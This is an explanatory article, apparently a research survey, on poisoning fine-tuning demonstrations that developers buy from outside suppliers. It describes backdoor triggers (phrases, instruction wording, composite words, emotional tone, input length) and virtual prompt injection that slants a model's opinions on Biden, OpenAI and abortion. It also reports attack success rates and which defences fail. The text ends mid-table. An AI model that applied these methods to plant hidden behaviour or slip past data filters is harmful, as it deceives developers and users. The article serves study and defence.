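# Poisoned demonstrations in fine-tuning data bought from outside suppliers

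## What are bought demonstrations, and what does it mean to poison them?

A demonstration pairs a prompt with the response a language model should learn to give, such as a tax question with a sound answer or a programming task with working code. Developers train their models to imitate these pairs, and they buy some of them from data suppliers, outside firms that pay contractors to write them. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among these firms, and bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the people they recruit. A demonstration is poisoned if someone has crafted it to teach the model a behaviour the developer does not want. Someone involved in writing the demonstrations, or an intruder in a supplier's systems, could slip poisoned pairs into a delivery, and the developer would then train the unwanted behaviour into the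 model.

The general name for this kind of tampering is data poisoning. Earlier research often dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where the attacker wanted the program to choose a wrong category. A language model writes free text, so an attacker can aim for more. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who wants the model to give slanted opinions on one political topic, or to add an extra line to every piece of code.

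### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 13 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) on up to 260 billion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer as an assistant should.

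In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains a pretrained model further to reproduce given responses to given prompts. *REALM* (2026), a paper on learning from annotators of uneven reliability, describes SFT on human-annotated demonstrations as the standard first step in aligning a model with what people want. The sets of demonstrations vary enormously in size. *Grove MoE* (2025) describes one that began with one to two million examples from human annotators and open-source material. The developers then added machine-written examples because human work was scarce and expensive. *REALM* cites earlier research in which a model trained on a small curated set matched models trained on orders of magnitude more data, which gives developers a reason to pay well for a modest number of excellent examples.

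Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes its own responses, each one is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes SFT as a warm-up for this stage. A behaviour planted during SFT is therefore already in the model when reinforcement learning begins.

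### The SFT objective

Take a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. SFT adjusts the model's weights so as to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p is the model's current probability for the next response token, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. Training therefore pushes most strongly to raise the probability of tokens to which the model gave low probability. The sum includes only the response tokens, and the prompt serves only as context.

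The formula has no term for truth, quality, or what the buyer intended. If a demonstration gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write that dose.

The formula also explains why a model picks up whatever a set of responses has in common. Each training step changes the weights a little to make a batch of responses more probable. A feature that many responses share, such as a courteous tone or a favourite software library, pulls the weights in much the same direction every time, while a detail peculiar to one response pulls them in a direction that few other examples repeat. Developers also tend to go through the set more than once. The Korean model in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) trained for four epochs, or full passes. Learning shared features makes SFT useful because a few thousand examples can teach a house style without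 anyone writing it down as a rule. An attacker can exploit the same process because it reinforces a shared habit whether the developer ordered it or somebody else put it there.

Because every probability in the sum depends on the prompt, the model can learn a habit that applies only to some prompts. This is useful when a developer wants the model to cite statutes in answers to legal questions but not in small talk.

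### The path of an order

The developer begins an order by writing a specification, which sets out the kind of task, the form of the answer and the standard it must meet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the preparatory steps for a related product, data for evaluating models: define the task precisely, write guidelines with worked examples of difficult cases, test them on a small group, then recruit annotators and have them label the same examples and discuss their disagreements. Commercial training data appears to be prepared in a similar way, though much of what outsiders know about it comes from the contractors.

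*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes the work of one contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, on a Mercor project. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and then a detailed list of the criteria that make an answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the finished work. Managers called the buyer only "the client", and nobody told Katya what the project was for.

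A contractor who wants to poison the data cannot target a particular company's model without first finding out whose model it will train. But a contractor who writes both the question and the answer can choose a behaviour and the circumstances in which it appears.

Reviewers often come from the same pool as writers. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a mathematician who did such work reports that other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt and answer. The mathematician also reports that half of the assigned tasks were reviews, which paid $25 an hour rather than the advertised $50. *VeriWeb* (2025), which presents a test for AI agents that search the web, describes a more elaborate process bought from a professional annotation company. Thirty annotators followed a written protocol to complete search tasks at $50 apiece. Two independent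 teams of two reviewers then checked each record's search logic, consistency of evidence and accuracy. A separate verifier checked the records after them, and any record that failed a requirement was rejected.

Suppliers and developers also commonly hide items with known answers in the queue and flag annotators who get too many of them wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this practice. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software to check that they work during the hours they bill and do not hand the job to an AI system.

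After delivery, the developer can run its own checks. The HyperCLOVA X THINK team, which used open-source and in-house data, checked every example for proper format, including whether code compiled. For reasoning data, it also checked whether software could verify the final answer. For the remaining data, it used a language model to score each example for helpfulness and safety, and dropped those with low scores.

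Nearly all of these controls check one demonstration, or one contractor's error rate, at a time. They suit careless or incompetent work. Poisoning can be different, because the fault may lie in a pattern across twenty demonstrations, each acceptable when a reviewer reads it alone. The pattern may also be hard to trace to its source. *REALM* notes that most pipelines merge annotators' work by majority vote before training and discard the record of who did what. A developer that finds one bad example in such a set cannot simply remove everything else the same annotator produced.

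Orders now extend well beyond chat. Fast Company Middle East describes a product that varies from task to task: prompts with ideal answers, criteria for grading, and corrections to a model's best current attempts. Not all of this is demonstration data. An ideal answer or a corrected attempt can go straight into SFT, whereas a list of criteria is more use for scoring responses in tests or in reinforcement learning. The demonstrations take several forms:

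- Question and answer pairs, the oldest and simplest kind.
- Code tasks, in which the response is a program or a change to one.
- Reasoning traces, the written intermediate steps that precede an answer. Each reasoning example for HyperCLOVA X THINK had a prompt, a rather free-form stretch of thinking and a concise final response.
- Records of an agent's actions, such as the searches and page visits by which someone completed a task on the web. One VeriWeb session took an hour or two.
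- Professional work, such as a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, describes firms that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering and build imitation copies of Salesforce and Excel to produce training data.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much bought material goes into any one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* states that the company "partnered with third parties" for data across many domains, but gives little more detail.

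### What the attacker can and cannot do

Experiments on poisoning start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker usually has limited power. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can get a small amount of data into the SFT set but cannot control the training algorithm or the model once it is in use. They also assume that the developer and users are honest. The attacker can either publish a dataset that the developer adopts or provide an annotation service, and the second route is the relevant one for bought data. Souly and colleagues similarly let the attacker alter a fixed number of examples at will. To keep the attack secret, they also require the model to behave normally and keep its abilities whenever the attacker's chosen signal is absent.

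*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that this kind of access, to data but not to weights, is the most common assumption in the literature. Other studies assume the attacker can do more, such as edit a model's weights directly. Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the training configuration and the developer's defences, and those differences can determine whether two results are comparable.

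The most doubtful assumption is that an attacker can add poisoned demonstrations at will. In laboratory studies, researchers write the poisoned demonstrations themselves and mix them into a clean set, and no reviewer rejects any for ignoring the guidelines. A contractor has to answer the tasks on offer and get the answers past reviewers. An insider at the supplier, or an intruder who changes files after review, would come closer to having the researchers' freedom. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, and that an adversary might infiltrate them, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with the public web.

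Two related attacks use other kinds of training data. In one, the attacker poisons web pages that a model learns from during pretraining. These pages are public text that an outsider can edit and that no developer ordered. In the other, the attacker poisons the preference ratings used in reinforcement learning by misreporting which of two responses is better. This corrupts the scoring instead of supplying text for the model to copy.

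### A set of 1,000 examples

We can define the remaining terms with an invented example. A developer buys 1,000 demonstrations of household advice. In 20 of them, the prompt asks how to remove a stain, and the response gives good instructions but recommends the same fictitious brand of soap. The other 980 cover cooking, repairs and general cleaning, and never mention the brand.

The *trigger* is the feature of an input that activates the planted behaviour, in this case the topic of stains. A trigger can also be a fixed phrase or a type of task, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers should now think of triggers as conditional patterns rather than single strings. A planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a *backdoor*. Twenty poisoned demonstrations could also make a model behave worse in general, without creating a backdoor, but testers would be more likely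 to notice.

The loss formula explains why the model learns the backdoor in the soap case. If mentioning the brand is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, a model that ignored the prompt would do best by naming the brand 2% of the time, for a total loss on that choice of about 98 over the 1,000 examples. A model that named the brand after every question about stains and never otherwise would have a loss close to zero. The 980 honest demonstrations help to create the backdoor and keep it hidden, because they penalise naming the brand in answer to any other question.

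This poison is *clean-label*, meaning each response is correct or at least plausible for its prompt. Yan and colleagues built their poisoned data this way, from valid pairs of instructions and responses. *Dirty-label* poison has a visibly wrong response. If the same 20 prompts were paired with gibberish or off-topic answers, a reviewer who opened one of them would see the fault. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned examples paired a harmful question with an answer that complied, when the developer would have wanted a refusal. The distinction depends partly on the reader, since a subtly wrong dose may look plausible to a general reviewer and absurd to a pharmacist.

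After training, the developer tests the model on 200 new questions about stains and 400 about other household matters. The brand appears in 150 of the answers about stains and 8 of the others.

| Measure | Definition | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Number of poisoned demonstrations | 20 |
| Poison share | Poison count divided by all demonstrations in the training set | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
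| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
| Spillover | Share of untriggered test inputs on which it appears anyway | 8 ÷ 400 = 2% |

An attack's success rate means little without the rate at which an unpoisoned model shows the same behavior. An unpoisoned model won't mention a fictitious brand, but it will sometimes express an opinion that an attacker wants to instill. Before poisoning, the model that Yan and colleagues used gave negative responses to 10% of their test instructions about abortion.

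Measured spillover depends on which untriggered inputs the tester picks. Souly and colleagues report its complement, which they call clean accuracy (98% in the soap case), and separately measure how the model reacts to phrases that resemble the trigger. Yan and colleagues used "contrast instructions", which are the same type as the triggered ones but on another subject. A test of the soap model should include questions about washing unstained clothes, because the brand might appear in those answers far more often than in answers about cooking, and an average over all 400 questions would hide the difference.

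Poison share is easier to misread than poison count because it is a percentage of the whole training set, and a single delivery is often only part of that set. If the developer mixes the 1,000 bought demonstrations into a set of 50,000, the share drops from 2% to 0.04% while the count stays at 20. The share can therefore look reassuringly small just because the training set is large, and Souly and colleagues argue that the count better predicts whether an attack will work. The share also counts a two-line answer and a two-hour agent record as one demonstration each, although the longer one adds many more terms to the loss.

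## How can a phrase be turned into a trigger?

The soap backdoor responds to a topic. A fixed phrase, such as a person's name, is a simpler trigger, and ordinary users will type it without knowing that it has any effect. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model give a favourable judgement of any text that contained a chosen phrase, regardless of the rest of the text. If the phrase were a politician's name, a model that screens comments for abuse would let through abusive comments that mention the politician.

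The researchers assumed an attacker who can slip roughly 50 to 500 examples into a much larger training set but cannot see the model's weights. They were considering developers who collect examples from the public. A contractor would have much the same power over the data, limited by any review the buyer does.

Such an attacker could simply write sentences that praise the phrase and label them positive. Wan and colleagues used a much simpler program than a language model to work out which sentences would create the strongest association between the phrase and the positive label.

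### A classifier that counts words

A linear word-count classifier has one weight for every word or short phrase in its vocabulary. To judge a text, it multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the text is positive:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_V x_V), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, wᵢ is its weight, and V is the size of the vocabulary. After normal training, "terrible" has a negative weight, "delightful" has a positive one, and a neutral name has a weight near zero. The attacker wants the trigger's weight, w_T, to be large enough to outweigh everything else in the text.

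For a training example with the label "positive", the loss is −log p, the same kind of loss as in SFT. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the trigger's weight changes, is:

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T (1 − p)

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so this example raises w_T by an amount proportional to x_T(1 − p). The increase is large if the phrase occurs many times and the classifier gave the positive label a low probability.

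A language model has no single weight for a name, but Wan and colleagues bet that the same two properties would make an example effective there too. They searched large collections of text that contained the trigger and gave each text x a score:

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x))

The count is the number of times the trigger occurs. The probability comes from a language model that the attacker trained as a stand-in for the victim's. Norm rescales each quantity so that its lowest value in the collection becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

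Wan and colleagues illustrate the score with four sentences, all labelled positive, whose trigger is "James Bond". The table gives their scores as if these four were the whole collection. The last column shows how much each sentence would push the trigger's weight if the probabilities came from the word-count classifier.

| Sentence, in paraphrase | Count | p(positive) | Normalised count | Normalised p | Score | x_T(1 − p) |
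|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The characters were bland, but Bond saved it | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| A puzzled question about Bond paired with Bond | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| A classic tale of loyalty and love | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| A new Bond film with the classic Bond elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The puzzled question ranks first because it has the most mentions and the lowest probability. Its gradient on the trigger's weight would be about 29 times as large as that of the tale of loyalty and love. The score is only a rough substitute for the gradient, because it subtracts where the gradient multiplies, but here both rank the sentences in the same order.

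The original figure has different scores (0.56, 0.32, 0.04 and 1.0, in the order of the table), which the formula cannot produce even if the sentences belong to a larger collection. The puzzled question has more mentions and a lower probability than the sentence about classic elements, so the formula always gives it a higher score, but its score in the figure is lower.

For clean-label poison, the attacker needs positive texts that look negative to a model, and these are rare. Many of the top-scoring texts were mislabelled negative ones, which Wan and colleagues removed by hand, leaving mostly mild praise. For dirty-label poison, they could take harshly negative texts and label them positive. They produced the collections by automatically replacing names in existing datasets with the trigger, which may explain some of the odder sentences. A reviewer might accept the label on the puzzled question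 but still find the text odd.

### What the poisoned models did

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an open language model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion weights. They used ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half the datasets concerned sentiment, such as whether a film review is favourable, and half toxicity, such as whether a comment is insulting. They spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples evenly over five of the datasets and trained for ten epochs. At 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data was poisoned.

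The researchers tested the models on thirteen tasks not used in training. Four were on sentiment, and nine were on threats, hate speech, obscenity and similar matters. All the test texts were negative and contained "James Bond". The attack counted as a success if the model chose the favourable label, which in a threat-detection task means "no threat".

With dirty-label poison, the models with 3 and 11 billion weights misclassified nearly 100% of these texts on average, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 92.8%. Results varied between training runs, and for the 3-billion-weight model the rate rose fairly steadily with the number of poisoned examples only when averaged over three runs.

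Clean-label poison, the relevant kind for an attacker whose work has to pass review, was weaker. It needed at least 100 examples to work well, and its success rate was 55.6% with 100, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Larger models were easier to poison with either kind.

The choice of phrase mattered less than one might expect. Wan and colleagues even made a model treat "this talentless actor" as a sign of approval. They also reversed the effect, so that "James Bond" caused the model to classify positive texts as negative, with a misclassification rate of 81%.

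Choosing texts by score helped on only some tasks. In a comparison with 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen texts did better than high-scoring ones on new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on new toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). The high-scoring texts spread the association more widely, to tasks that looked less like the poisoned ones. An attacker who cares about only one kind of task might therefore not need the scoring.

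### Errors on any task

In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the prompt contained the trigger. They used 756 training tasks and 119 unseen test tasks, including title writing and question answering. Each poisoned example had the trigger in its prompt and either a random word or the trigger itself as its response. All the poison was dirty-label, and a reviewer would reject "James Bond" as the answer to a question about how often a society awards a prize.

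Training the models to repeat the trigger cut their scores by an average of 39.3 points when the trigger appeared, compared with 20.0 points for random words. But the models often produced a single letter or nothing instead of repeating the trigger. Their outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model on the same inputs. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one (47.4 against 46.2).

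The damage depended on how many different tasks the poison covered. Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied the number of tasks they came from. With only two poisoned tasks, the model lost 10.6 points when the trigger appeared. This was barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost, because a stray name in the input also hurts an unpoisoned model's performance. With 36 tasks, the loss was between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every run. A model trained on the same odd response in two tasks can learn it as specific to those tasks, so a contractor confined to one narrow project would find this attack difficult.

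### What the defences cost

Poisoned examples tend to have a high loss, because their labels are wrong or because the attacker picked ones that a model would predict poorly. Wan and colleagues used this to filter the data. They trained a model for two epochs on a set with 100 dirty-label examples, ranked all the examples by loss, and discarded the 6.3% with the highest loss. This removed roughly 300 examples, including 50 of the poisoned ones. They then trained a new model on the rest.

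They also tried limiting how much the models learned from the data. The models picked up the poison more slowly than the legitimate tasks, so training could stop after they had learned most of the tasks but before they had learned most of the poison. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, had a similar effect.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
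|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Discard the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Each of these defenses has a drawback, which a developer would have to accept without knowing whether the data contained any poison. The filter also works less well if the model has trained for too long. After six epochs, a model has already learned the poisoned examples and no longer assigns them a high loss, so Wan and colleagues would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half the poison.

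Filtering out the most surprising examples could also discard much of the expert data a developer paid for. Developers pay specialists for answers that the model would not have produced by itself, and those answers have a high loss too.

### Whole instructions as triggers

A defender can search for a phrase that recurs in a few hundred training texts, and much of the later research looked for less conspicuous triggers. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instruction, the part of the prompt that tells the model what to do, and left the texts and their labels alone. To poison a set of film reviews this way, an attacker picks a small share of examples that all have the same correct label and replaces their usual request to judge the review with a differently worded one. The model learns to give that label whenever it sees the new wording.

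Each poisoned example is a sensible request with a correct answer. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write the substitute instructions and tested them on four classification datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets, and types of question. On FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained version of T5, the average attack success rate was 95.4%. The best of five methods that altered the texts rather than the instructions, also with correct labels, averaged 46.0%, and inserting rare nonsense words into the texts achieved 17.1%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions give the instructions more weight than the text that follows. The attack also worked on GPT-2 and Llama 2 models.

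A trigger can be too subtle to work well. When Xu and colleagues changed one word of the instruction to a synonym, the average success rate was only 12.4%, probably because the new instruction was too similar to the old one for the model to tell them apart reliably. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD raised the rate to 80.4%, but any reviewer would notice that sentence. The best instructions were different enough for the model to distinguish from the original but still looked ordinary to a person.

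Models poisoned on one dataset also gave the planted label on 15 other datasets when given the trigger instruction, even where that label made no sense as an answer. ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence improbable, lowered the success rate of the most effective trigger instructions by less than four percentage points on every dataset, since no single word in them was out of place. Putting a few clean worked examples into the prompt helped more. On film reviews, this cut the success rate from 96.5% to 48.6% for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights.

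A contractor who writes the prompts could slip in such an instruction, but using the backdoor afterwards is harder because someone has to give the finished model the same instruction. A person who posts abusive comments, for example, does not usually write the instructions for the model that screens them. Xu and colleagues note that they poisoned only classification tasks, where the model picks from a short list of labels, and that open-ended writing needs more study. They did get Llama 2 to produce fixed toxic strings more than 90% of the time.

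### Triggers in several parts

If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will set off the backdoor by accident and somebody will notice. The backdoor in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead requires two common words to appear together, one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. Neither word has an effect alone.

A model trained only on examples with both words may learn to react to just one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore added counterexamples, in which only part of the trigger appears and the response is normal. These serve the same purpose as the 980 honest demonstrations in the soap case, but the attacker has to supply them. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is two for a two-word trigger and six for a three-word trigger. Trigger words can also appear in the wrong part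 of the prompt, so Huang and colleagues considered seven kinds of counterexample for text tasks.

On a dataset of emotional messages, a Llama model with 7 billion weights gave the planted label in 100% of triggered cases and in at most 2.06% of cases where it should not have. Huang and colleagues also tested four other text models of similar size and models that take images, for which one part of the trigger was a red patch in the picture.

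Huang and colleagues describe this result as needing 3% poison, but that figure covers only the examples with the full trigger. By default, each kind of counterexample is as numerous as the triggered examples, so an attacker who used all seven kinds would have to add counterexamples amounting to another 21% of the dataset. These would pass review easily because their responses are correct, but the attacker would have to supply 24% of the dataset in total, and few contractors write that much. The paper didn't need to address this limit because it assumed an attacker who trains the whole model and then offers it to others.

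Splitting the trigger also makes each part of the prompt look more natural. Huang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On the emotion dataset, adding one word to the instruction raised its perplexity by about 505, and adding two raised it by about 1,601. A filter that checks each part separately would measure only the smaller increase in the instruction.

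A trigger can use the length of the input, either alone or combined with a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) plants behaviour that appears only when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens, and reports near-perfect success rates on all the models tested. In a variation, the input must also start with a particular nonsense word. The training data for this version covers long and short inputs, each with and without the word, and only the long inputs with the word have a malicious response. Length is the weaker signal, so the word tends to outweigh it unless the attacker chooses the examples carefully. A reviewer who read every prompt would find no suspicious phrase in the examples that rely on length alone.

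### Tone of voice as a trigger

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used the emotional tone of a request as the trigger. Their threat model is close to a real purchase, in that the attacker is an outside data provider who contributes a small part of the training set and has no control over training. They sorted emotions on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to agitated. They then had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in a chosen tone, such as furious impatience, while keeping the task the same. The rewritten requests need not share any word or sentence pattern.

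With a poison share of 1%, which meant 364 examples in their general instruction dataset, the success rate on that dataset was above 99% for all four main models. These were versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights each. Three somewhat newer models with 8 or 9 billion weights gave similar results. Liu and colleagues also tried older triggers at the same poison share, which allows a direct comparison on Llama 2:

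| Trigger | General instructions | News topics | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare nonsense word | 1.0% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Two common words in different parts of the prompt | 90.0% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Fixed opening phrase | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional tone | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense word could make a model choose a wrong label, but it almost never made one write a whole planted sentence. The two-word trigger, which Huang and colleagues had studied with an attacker who controlled training, also worked when the attacker only supplied data, but it was much easier to defend against than emotional tone. ONION cut the two-word trigger's success rate on general instructions from 90.0% to 11.7%, but lowered that of emotional tone only from 99.6% to 99.5%. A filter that looks for unusual clusters among the training examples caught none of the emotional examples in the question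 dataset.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the models were reacting to tone or just to capital letters and exclamation marks. When they rewrote 200 emotional requests in neutral language with the same meaning, the success rate fell to zero, from between 93% and 99% depending on the emotion. Removing only the capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji left the average success rate at 93.1%, so the models had learned something broader than typography.

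They go too far, however, when they conclude that such surface features cannot activate the backdoor by themselves. Emoji added to neutral requests activated it 31.0% of the time on average, and emoji, capitals and repeated punctuation together did so 45.3% of the time. Many cheerful or irritated users of a deployed model would write like this, so the planted behaviour would probably be discovered quickly.

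One defence, CleanGen, did work. During generation, it compares the suspect model's probability for each token with a trusted model's, and replaces any token whose probability is far higher in the suspect model. It requires a clean model trained for a similar task, which a developer may not have.

A reviewer at the supplier could find this poison more simply by looking for repeated answers. In the general instruction data, Liu and colleagues paired every emotional request with the same irrelevant sentence about humanity and artificial intelligence, so the delivery would contain 364 identical answers to 364 unrelated questions, many of them rude.

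## How can a topic or a task activate a hidden instruction?

An attacker can avoid this telltale repetition by planting an instruction instead of a fixed sentence. The poisoned answers then differ, and each responds to its own question, but all follow the hidden instruction.

Yan and colleagues call this instruction a virtual prompt and call the attack virtual prompt injection. In their main example, a user asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan. The model answers as if the user had also asked it to describe Biden negatively, and the user sees only the unfavourable analysis.

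Formally, the attacker chooses a set of inputs X_t, which is the trigger, and a virtual prompt p. The backdoored model M should then treat any input x as follows:

M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to X_t

M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

The sign ⊕ means that one text follows the other. Nobody can list every possible question about Biden, so the attacker defines X_t by a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The definition concerns only behaviour, so the words of p need not exist anywhere in the model, as long as it answers as if the user had typed them.

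### Answers written under a hidden instruction

The attacker builds the poisoned demonstrations in three steps. First, the attacker collects varied questions and requests on the topic, which Yan and colleagues got from ChatGPT. Next, a writer answers each one with the virtual prompt attached to it. Yan and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the writer, and their virtual prompt asked for a subtle slant where appropriate. Finally, the attacker removes the virtual prompt and pairs each answer with the original question or request. A contractor could get the same result by keeping the instruction in mind while writing.

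The rule isn't written in any demonstration, so the model has to learn it from what the answers have in common. An answer about Biden's health policy and one about his childhood share few words, but both are critical of him. As in the soap case, training reinforces the shared feature, and ordinary answers on other subjects keep the model from applying it there. The model already learned to write critical prose in pretraining, so SFT only has to teach it when to do so.

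Researchers use the same effect deliberately in context distillation, where one model answers with a prompt and another is trained to give the same answers without it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test backdoor made this way. A teacher model answers ordinary requests under a hidden instruction to steer the conversation towards whales. A student model is then trained, without that instruction, to give those answers when a marker appears in the request.

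A planted instruction can be useful. Yan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written under an instruction to reason step by step. After training, the model solved 15.5% of a set of school maths problems, up from 5.5%, and its average answer grew from 19 words to 69.

### Slanted opinions

Yan and colleagues ran these experiments on Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned on 52,002 examples written by text-davinci-003. They replaced 520 of the examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones and trained the version with 7 billion weights. They then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic. ChatGPT rated the sentiment of each answer from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative.

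| Share of negative answers | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Unpoisoned Alpaca, with the instruction typed in | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Poisoned Alpaca, with nothing typed in | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| text-davinci-003, with the instruction typed in | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model followed the unwritten instruction far better than the unpoisoned one followed the same instruction in plain text. It came close to the much more capable model that had written its poisoned answers, so the 44.5% rate of negative answers about Biden may be about as high as this attack could go. Some of the test questions ask for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements, and a negative answer to those would look strange. Poisoning more than 1% of the data made no difference. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the rate was 40%,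 and with 26 examples it was 26%.

These rates might be lower with real users, who would ask about Biden in more varied ways. ChatGPT wrote the test questions by the same procedure as the training questions, although Yan and colleagues dropped those too similar in wording.

The slant also lowered the quality of answers to questions about the topic. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The teacher's ratings fell about as much when it was given the instruction, so the bias itself probably caused the drop. Quality hardly changed on general questions, so a developer who tests only general ability would miss the problem. A user might miss it too. When asked about Biden and gun violence, the poisoned model listed his proposals much as the unpoisoned one did, then added that many critics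 considered them inadequate.

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to steer because the pretraining data contains so much discussion of it. Their results for positive steering fit this explanation poorly, since the share of positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger change than negative steering produced. The teacher model may be the cause instead. Even when given the instruction, it gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time, so the poisoned examples on that topic probably contained less slant to learn from.

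Positive steering had little room to improve the answers about Biden and OpenAI, because the unpoisoned model already gave positive answers more than 80% of the time. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found the same limit when they repeated the attack on the chat version of Llama 2, using answers from GPT-4. They had a newer model score the negativity of each response from 0 to 1. At a poison share of 5%, negative steering raised the score from 0.13 to 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI, so the topics ranked in the same order as in the original experiment. Positive steering lowered the score only to 0.10 or 0.11. Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and they raised the poison share as high as 100%. The attack got no stronger, which agrees with the early saturation that Yan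 and colleagues saw.

The effect also appeared in OpenAI's proprietary models. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison a version of GPT-3.5, which then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for an unpoisoned model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant political bias from a sentiment-steering dataset. OpenAI's moderation system blocked a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, after fine-tuning.

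### Neighbouring topics and honest examples

Yan and colleagues checked nine contrast topics for each target. The model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and about Donald Trump 36.0% of the time, up from 35.5%. The largest change on any contrast topic was in the model poisoned against OpenAI, whose negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. A large set of varied training examples was apparently enough to confine the slant to its target, without the special counterexamples that Huang and colleagues needed for their two-word trigger.

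Honest examples on the target topic weaken the attack. Only seven instructions in the original Alpaca data mention Biden, so there were almost no honest examples to counteract the poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues kept about 260 poisoned examples in the training set and added honest answers to questions about Biden. They did the same for a second attack, which inserts a line into Python code.

| Honest examples on the topic | Poisoned share of the topic's examples | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the planted line |
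|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | About 100% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
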